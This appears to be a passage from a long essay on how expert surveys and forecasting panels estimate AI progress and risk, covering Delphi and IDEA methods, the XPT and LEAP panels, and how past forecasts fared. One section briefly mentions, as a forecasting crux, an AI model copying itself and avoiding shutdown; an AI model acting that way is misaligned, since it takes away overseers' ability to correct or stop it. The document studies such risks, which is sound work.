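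*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study in that emerging field, shows why some check on experts is useful. Its experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. One seems to have overlooked the baseline figure and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same estimates whether the AI could do easy tasks or hard ones. The study concedes that all the experts might be far from the truth. Seed questions might have exposed the careless answers, although these two could be spotted just by reading them.

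The full classical model is impractical for a survey as large as ESPAI. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending a questionnaire to a long list of experts to quantify uncertainty, and prefer interviews or supervised meetings. Half of the ESPAI respondents spent 16 minutes or less on the survey, which is too little time to also answer ten seed questions with three answers each.

AI Impacts could still test the combined forecast without scoring individuals. It could write thirty seed questions about the following year and give each respondent two at random. With well over a thousand respondents, each question would get around a hundred answers, enough to build an average curve. Within a year, readers could check whether the true values fall inside the curve's intervals as often as they should, which would give some evidence on whether the curve is too narrow, too wide or off to one side.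 Cooke and Goossens have no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the combined forecast is acceptably calibrated.

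## Panels that deliberate or report repeatedly

ESPAI respondents answer alone and don't learn why others gave different answers. Some other researchers show experts each other's answers and reasons, then ask them again. Others put new questions to the same experts every month. Both designs take far more of each expert's time than a mass survey, so the groups are smaller.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* gives its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. After each round, the organisers show everyone an anonymised summary of the group's answers and reasons, and each expert may revise her own. Anonymity should stop people from following the most senior member of the group. An expert can also learn from the others' reasons that she has misread the question.

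IDEA is a modified Delphi process whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts first study the background material and each make a private estimate with a written reason. The organisers collect the estimates, lead a discussion of the main disagreements and send out a summary. Everyone then makes a second estimate, but nobody has to change her answer or agree with the others. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

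IDEA also asks about uncertainty differently from Cooke's method, which fixes the quantiles in advance. Under IDEA, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, her best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies within her range. For example, she might give a range of 5% to 40%, a best guess of 15%, and 80% confidence in the range.

Discussion can make people agree more without improving the group's forecast. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event at 10%, 20% and 60%, and after talking they all say 30%. If the event doesn't happen, their individual Brier scores average 0.137 before the discussion and 0.09 after it (lower is better). But averaging their first answers would also have given a forecast of 30%, with the same score of 0.09.

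Discussion improves a panel's forecast only if it moves the average towards the truth, perhaps because someone who said 60% had misunderstood something. It makes the forecast worse if someone who said 10% had the best evidence but gave in to the others. Organisers can check whether the forecast improved by scoring the first and last averages on questions that have since resolved. To tell whether discussion was the cause, they would also need a randomly chosen part of the panel to revise without seeing anyone else's answers, because people may improve just by reconsidering.

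### Estimates for AI-assisted attacks

Researchers have applied IDEA to AI risks that they can break into steps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* covers the step of a cyberattack in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical language model could solve in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests. They then estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help, which let the researchers link a test result to a probability.

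*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends this to whole attacks. Its model of one kind of ransomware attack has ten risk factors and five tasks per benchmark, so a full set of estimates required 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range and a reason. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped factors whose baseline probability was at least 85%.

Narrow questions are closer to what experts know, but small errors can build up. If a model multiplies ten factors and the experts overestimate each by 20%, the result will be about six times too high. Errors would partly cancel out if they went in different directions, but not if the experts shared a tendency to overrate AI.

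Biological attacks are harder to estimate than cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that haven't occurred. It recommends training panelists in calibration and including specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that few people understand both AI development and a particular danger, and that these procedures are expensive. Discussion can't supply knowledge that no panelist has, and the report leaves open whether superforecasters could fill the gap on such technical questions.

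### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to dangerous capabilities. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.

Saeri and colleagues emailed people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached people through professional networks and let experts nominate themselves on a public form. Of the 826 people invited through the first two channels, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Response rates for the other two couldn't be tracked. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks are probably more worried about those risks than most experts, as the researchers acknowledge. Only nine participants said they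 worked at frontier AI companies.

The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". In later rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments and summaries, at least some of them AI-generated. The researchers also pre-filled each person's previous answers. This saved time but made it easiest to leave answers unchanged, so participants didn't necessarily hold those answers firmly.

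If organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, participants' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the average still exceeded 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24. Saeri and colleagues described these measures only briefly, so participants may have imagined quite different policies.

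These figures are means, which a minority of very high answers can raise, so they don't show that most participants put each of the 18 risks at 10% or more. Saeri and colleagues say that participants disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

Participants also rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists know more about their subject, but they may have chosen it because it worried them. When all participants picked up to three top concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%.

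### What counts as catastrophic

Under the study's definition, a catastrophe is an event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in one of eight other areas, such as privacy or democratic norms. A wave of fraud and a deadly pandemic could therefore both qualify. Treating a million deaths as equal to $100 billion in losses values each life at $100,000, which few people would accept.

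The financial threshold is also much easier to reach. One participant thought it would be hard to keep the costs of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. That adds up to $100 billion over five years, if the yearly costs are meant to be added together. Another participant asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. For example, a biased medical formula might cause deaths, but so might the method it replaced.

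Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophic harm at $10 billion. They raised it after six experts tested the questionnaire, because estimates of existing damage were already above that amount. With the lower threshold, participants would have had to call some current harms catastrophic, and the probabilities could have been close to 100%. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" losses, because "severe" still ended at $10 billion. Anyone who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it down to "severe" or up to "catastrophic".

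The XPT used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that comparable estimates from forecasting tournaments were between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The difference in definition must explain part of the gap, but the groups also differed. Researchers would have to ask one panel about both thresholds to separate the two effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of LEAP that took a clearer approach. Panelists estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of the world's population, and answered separate questions about smaller harms and the cost of cybercrime.

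The count of 18 also depends on the 10% threshold, which Saeri and colleagues chose only as a reference point. They warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. False information, for example, had a mean of 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

One also can't combine the 18 figures as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and one can't calculate it from their results.

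### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade other participants. The institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other people's forecasts.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts on the various risks. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

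This is surprising, because learning that a capable person gives a figure eight times higher or lower than yours should change your mind a little. Some participants later blamed the format. One described a team of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, in which feedback often took more than a week. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

It also matters who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that experts who join and stay in such a tournament are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments about extinction. That is a guess, but the experts who arrived at the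 3% after a long debate were clearly not a cross-section of AI researchers.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, but that skill doesn't show that their estimates were right.

### Twenty-two people and their cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

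The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change had causes other than the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

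The definition was again narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. It excluded a future in which AI systems take permanent control but leave billions of people living comfortably, which could count as disempowerment in ESPAI. The 20% and ESPAI's 5% therefore measure different beliefs.

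The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and mostly chose ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

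Such a small reduction is less strange than it looks, because evidence may move a forecaster a long way, but she can't know in advance that it will move her towards the other side. The institute illustrates a fairly informative crux with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives the crux a 20% chance of coming true. Her estimate rises to 3.37% if it does and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. The average of these, weighted by their chances, must still be 1%, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate, she should already have raised it.

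The groups agreed more about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low within the next thousand years, compared with 40% in the worried group. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

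Some of the disagreement came from the groups' different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group thought about what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. More facts about AI may not settle which starting point is better, at least not by 2030. The medians are also weak evidence of how common either view is, because each side had only 11 people and the institute chose them because they disagreed.

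### LEAP

LEAP tracks opinions over time rather than trying to produce agreement. Its organisers send five or six questions a month and plan to continue for at least three years. They looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answered.

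Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as the median ESPAI respondent. Most questions come with background data and rules for deciding who was right, so readers can check many of the forecasts later. They can also read the experts' reasons.

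Selection is still a problem. Only about 7% of the people on LEAP's main invitation lists took part, less than half of ESPAI's response rate, though LEAP requires a much bigger commitment. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents to the first survey. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents.

The institute corrects for this by weighting the answers to match the original invitation list, and its main results hardly changed. This suggests that uneven response rates across the traits it recorded didn't distort the results much. But weighting roughly doubles the influence of the company staff who answered, which won't fix the error if they think differently from their colleagues who didn't answer.

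LEAP also separates two kinds of variation that a single average hides. One is disagreement between experts, and the other is each expert's own uncertainty. The institute uses the formula

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 100. The two means are each 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100, which is half of the total.

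Across the questions in the first three surveys that allowed this calculation, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. A chart of everyone's best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the variation. In forecasts of the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist, individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation for 2025 and 53% for 2030, so disagreement made up a larger share for the later date. The true share from individual uncertainty should be higher if LEAP's experts are overconfident, as most experts in Cooke's panels were.

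LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds, whereas ESPAI mostly compares different samples. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes in the averages are small, but 15% of participants moved up by more than one point and 11% moved down by more than one.

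The same survey shows why a panel's dates still need careful reading. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together, these medians imply only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance of agreement by 2065 if it happens before 2100, which implies about a 60% chance by 2065 overall. Without the condition, their date for even odds would be between 2050 and 2065.

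Panelists who answer repeatedly can also influence each other. The institute publishes the results, so panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's before they answer again. If their views move together, they may be responding to the same progress in AI or to each other. The institute could test this by putting some of the repeated questions to a new random sample from the same invitation list. If newcomers who haven't seen the earlier results give similar answers, conformity is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift.

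## How expert forecasts about AI have turned out

We can now compare some of the forecasts from these surveys and panels with what happened. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT participants on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, which covered AI, green technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Participants had answered them in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

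### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in a forecasting tournament were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, who would have scored around the 3rd percentile of participants.

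But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

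On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
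| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

One surprise of this kind wouldn't prove much, because about one in twelve events with a probability of 8.6% should happen. Four in the same direction look worse, but they aren't independent, because all four questions depended on the general pace of AI progress. On each question, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, we could multiply those ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If we treat them as a single question, the results favour the experts by between two and four to one.

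The experts may also have done better on AI because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study. On climate technology, the same tendency made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

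### Accuracy and views on extinction

The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The superforecasters weren't measurably better than the AI experts on these questions. This weakens a common argument for preferring their 0.38% chance of extinction from AI to the experts' 3%, which is that superforecasters have proved to be better at forecasting. But the results don't support the experts' higher estimate either, since people who scored well were no more worried than people who scored badly.

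The test could have missed a weak relationship, because with 169 participants a true correlation of 0.1 would usually be indistinguishable from zero. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which may obscure a link between accuracy on AI and views about AI risk. More questions will resolve in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

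### Which milestones came early and which came late

The ESPAI forecasts go back further, to 2016, when AI Impacts asked researchers to predict when each of 32 tasks would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. AI Impacts repeated these questions in 2022 and again in 2023, when it added seven harder tasks. Levermore (2023) and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 forecasts against events up to early 2023, and the last five rows of this table come from those checks.

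| Milestone | Year with even odds (survey round) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023) | Reached in September 2026 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 (2016), mid-2040s (2022 and 2023) | Largely reached by late 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 (2016), 2033 or earlier (2023) | Almost certainly reached by 2026 |
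| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 (2016) | Reached in 2022 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 (2016) | Reached in 2019 |
| Beat the best human players at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 (2016) | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen | 2022 (2016) | Not reached by February 2023 |
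| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 (2016) | Not reached by February 2023 |

The 2022 survey's date for theorems is approximate because Grace and colleagues show that year's task forecasts only in charts. However, they found no detectable change in the answers to this question between 2022 and 2023.

The largest errors by far were in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. In 2023 researchers gave AI even odds of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years, and it took three. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

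The ESPAI question required a solution "without more input from humans", but credit for the first of these proofs is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI says this work couldn't have influenced its model. The milestone doesn't depend on who is right, because other long-standing problems would also count. In *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026), Retraction Watch reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model mostly received one prompt per problem.

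The milestone about theorems also requires AI to come up with the theorems it proves, and it is harder to judge whether AI has done this when people supply the problems. But AI has at least found answers that people didn't expect. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes a proof about how quickly computers can multiply large grids of numbers. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI had to discover the right statement as well as prove it.

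The earlier record is much more balanced. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers' answers implied about nine. His table also allows a rough check of their calibration:

| Chance researchers gave the task | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

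With so few tasks, this is about as close a match as one could expect. Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The score would have been worse if researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (about 0.29). So in 2016 they were roughly right about the overall pace of progress over the next few years.

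There is less evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI achieved, would also have scored 0.21. That comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because nobody knew the 31% in advance and Levermore counted any chance between 10% and 50% as 10%. Counting those chances as 25% improves their score to about 0.19. Levermore judged that AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

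These verdicts involve some guesswork. Levermore was unsure how many tasks had been achieved, partly because labs don't publish everything they can do, and his 90% confidence interval was 7 to 15. In February 2023 he counted a good high-school history essay as not yet achieved, while Asterisk dates that achievement to 2023.

Researchers also seem not to have known everything AI could already do. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in the later rounds, whether or not AI could already do them. In both 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for winning at poker was still some years ahead, although Asterisk dates that milestone to 2019. A computer vision researcher has little reason to follow poker programs, but an expert who doesn't know what AI can already do is likely to give dates that are too late.

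### Forecasts for the next year or two

There has been less time to test the forecasts of LEAP's panelists, but one soon proved too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

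The error is smaller than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed this out and noted that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three. The same reader noted that earlier models had each solved one problem but had together solved three. Still, experts had expected it to take five years to reach GPT-5.2's score, and it took weeks. A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel were less cautious and expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

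Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. Panelists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

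The median expert also gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length it completes 80% of the time grew equally fast after May, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

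In 2025 LEAP's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. It did so within about a year. The forecast was above 50%, so it scores fairly well if judged only on whether the event happened by the deadline. But if the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the period, they would have given each year only about a 4% chance. A forecast with a distant deadline can therefore score well even if the forecaster was badly wrong about the timing.

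A different group did better on short-run questions. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of that year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, with human experts at 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
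| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

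The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention. Some of the accuracy on benchmarks was luck. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. People who answered the FrontierMath question before the announcement forecast too low, and those who answered afterwards forecast somewhat too high, so the errors largely cancelled out in the overall median.

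The survey's starting revenue figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue instead rose almost fivefold in a year, so most of the error came from growth that few people expected.

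Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration and much better than that of most of Cooke's experts. For revenue, only 58% did.

AI Digest recruited participants mainly through social media and its newsletter, so they weren't a cross-section of AI researchers. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't necessarily support these views. The AI Futures Project says that a naive reading would put the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, but participants who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than the rest, though the difference was well within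 chance (p = .39). One explanation, from Epoch AI, is that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that they are a poor guide to how close HLMI is.

### Dates for AGI in 2026

In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming in both cases that it comes before 2100. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

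- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The date is the year in which more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists. This is easier to reach than HLMI in two ways, because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. Yet the experts' date is three years later than the 2047 ESPAI respondents gave for HLMI in 2023. Requiring a commercial product and a majority vote might add a few years, but probably not as many as including every kind of physical work would. The superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts in the XPT, but they are not on this question.

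Other forecasters moved to much earlier dates in late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026).

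These forecasts are about twenty years earlier than LEAP's, but the definitions differ, and "minimal" AGI is presumably easier to reach than a system that beats strong professionals in every office job. The forecasters differ too, since the AI Futures Project already expected fast progress and Legg works for a company trying to build AGI. LEAP's panelists also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. The institute would have to ask the same panel the same question again to find out how much those results changed expert opinion.

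### How far to adjust other forecasts

Expert panels' record since 2022 is a good reason to expect next year's best score on a programming or mathematics test to be higher than a panel predicts. But adding a fixed amount to every forecast would make some less accurate. The AI Digest participants' forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to master several games and laundry sooner than it did. It is probably better to compare the panel's figure with the recent trend, which was at least as accurate as the XPT participants' forecasts, and to ask for an explanation if the panel expects a slowdown.

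The record looks more one-sided than it is because we can identify forecasts that were too late sooner than those that were too early. A forecast of even odds by 2050 can turn out to be too late at any time, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2050 has passed. In 2023 researchers gave even odds that robots would be able to wire a new house by 2040 and that AI would be able to write a good machine-learning paper by 2042. If those dates are too early, we won't know for years. A fairer test uses only forecasts whose dates have passed. When Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts, AI had achieved four of the eight tasks that researchers had given at least a 50% chance of being achieved by then.

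People also choose which results to publicise. A coding forecast that fails within weeks makes a better story than one still on course. The AI Futures Project reported that three of its staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. Those results are impressive, but the project named only staff who had agreed to share theirs. Anyone who cites a forecaster's successes should say how many forecasts that person made and how many have resolved.

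Underestimates of what AI can do are weaker evidence about how people will use it, because adoption depends on prices, laws and habits, which benchmarks don't measure. The AI Digest revenue forecasts were far too low, so adoption can also be faster than expected. But the same forecasters expected more than three times as much public concern as there was, and the XPT's climate experts expected machines to capture sixty times as much carbon dioxide as the machines did.

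The record of past forecasts hardly affects estimates of extinction risk. One can think of the risk this century as the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. The typical sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in most economically relevant fields by 2100, and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If recent progress convinced her that such AI was certain to arrive, and nothing else changed, her estimate would rise only to about 0.13%. She would have to raise it much further if she thought that faster progress left too little time to make AI safe, but none of the forecasts scored so far tests that belief.

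## How the numbers are used in policy and how to cite them

In February 2026, governments received the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reported that experts gave AI even odds of solving 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Five months later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) put the best score on FrontierMath at 88%. The forecast and the score may not cover exactly the same problems, but AI had apparently passed the level forecast for 2030 about four years early.

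Bengio and colleagues named the Forecasting Research Institute as their source but didn't say when the experts answered, how many there were or how much they disagreed. The missing date matters most because forecasts about AI tests become outdated so quickly.

### Expert opinion in official reports

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. In it, Bengio and colleagues quote a forecast of the chance that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The report helpfully separates the two groups and calls the study a pilot. But it then says that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.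 A hurried reader could easily miss that this can only mean the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%.

They give no figure for the likelihood of loss of control. They write that expert opinion on it "varies greatly", and they trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. This explanation is more useful than a median to a minister deciding what to monitor. But "varies greatly" could describe a field in which one researcher in a hundred is worried, or one in which half are, and a survey can show which is closer. Among the people who got ESPAI's question about an inability to control AI, 51% gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. Citing that figure with the response rate would have shown that the worry isn't confined to a few people.

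The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel to document both consensus and disagreement. The panel writes that AI won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted", but doesn't give their predictions. Experts in the XPT had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, but a reader could equally take "many experts" to mean people who thought it impossible.

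Politicians' claims can be much looser. *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, an article by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes a speaker as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction at between 10% and 50% if companies build superintelligence. The quote doesn't name a survey. If it refers to ESPAI, it is wrong, because only 47% of respondents gave 10% or more on the general extinction question, and some of those gave more than 50%. That question also covered disempowerment and didn't mention superintelligence.

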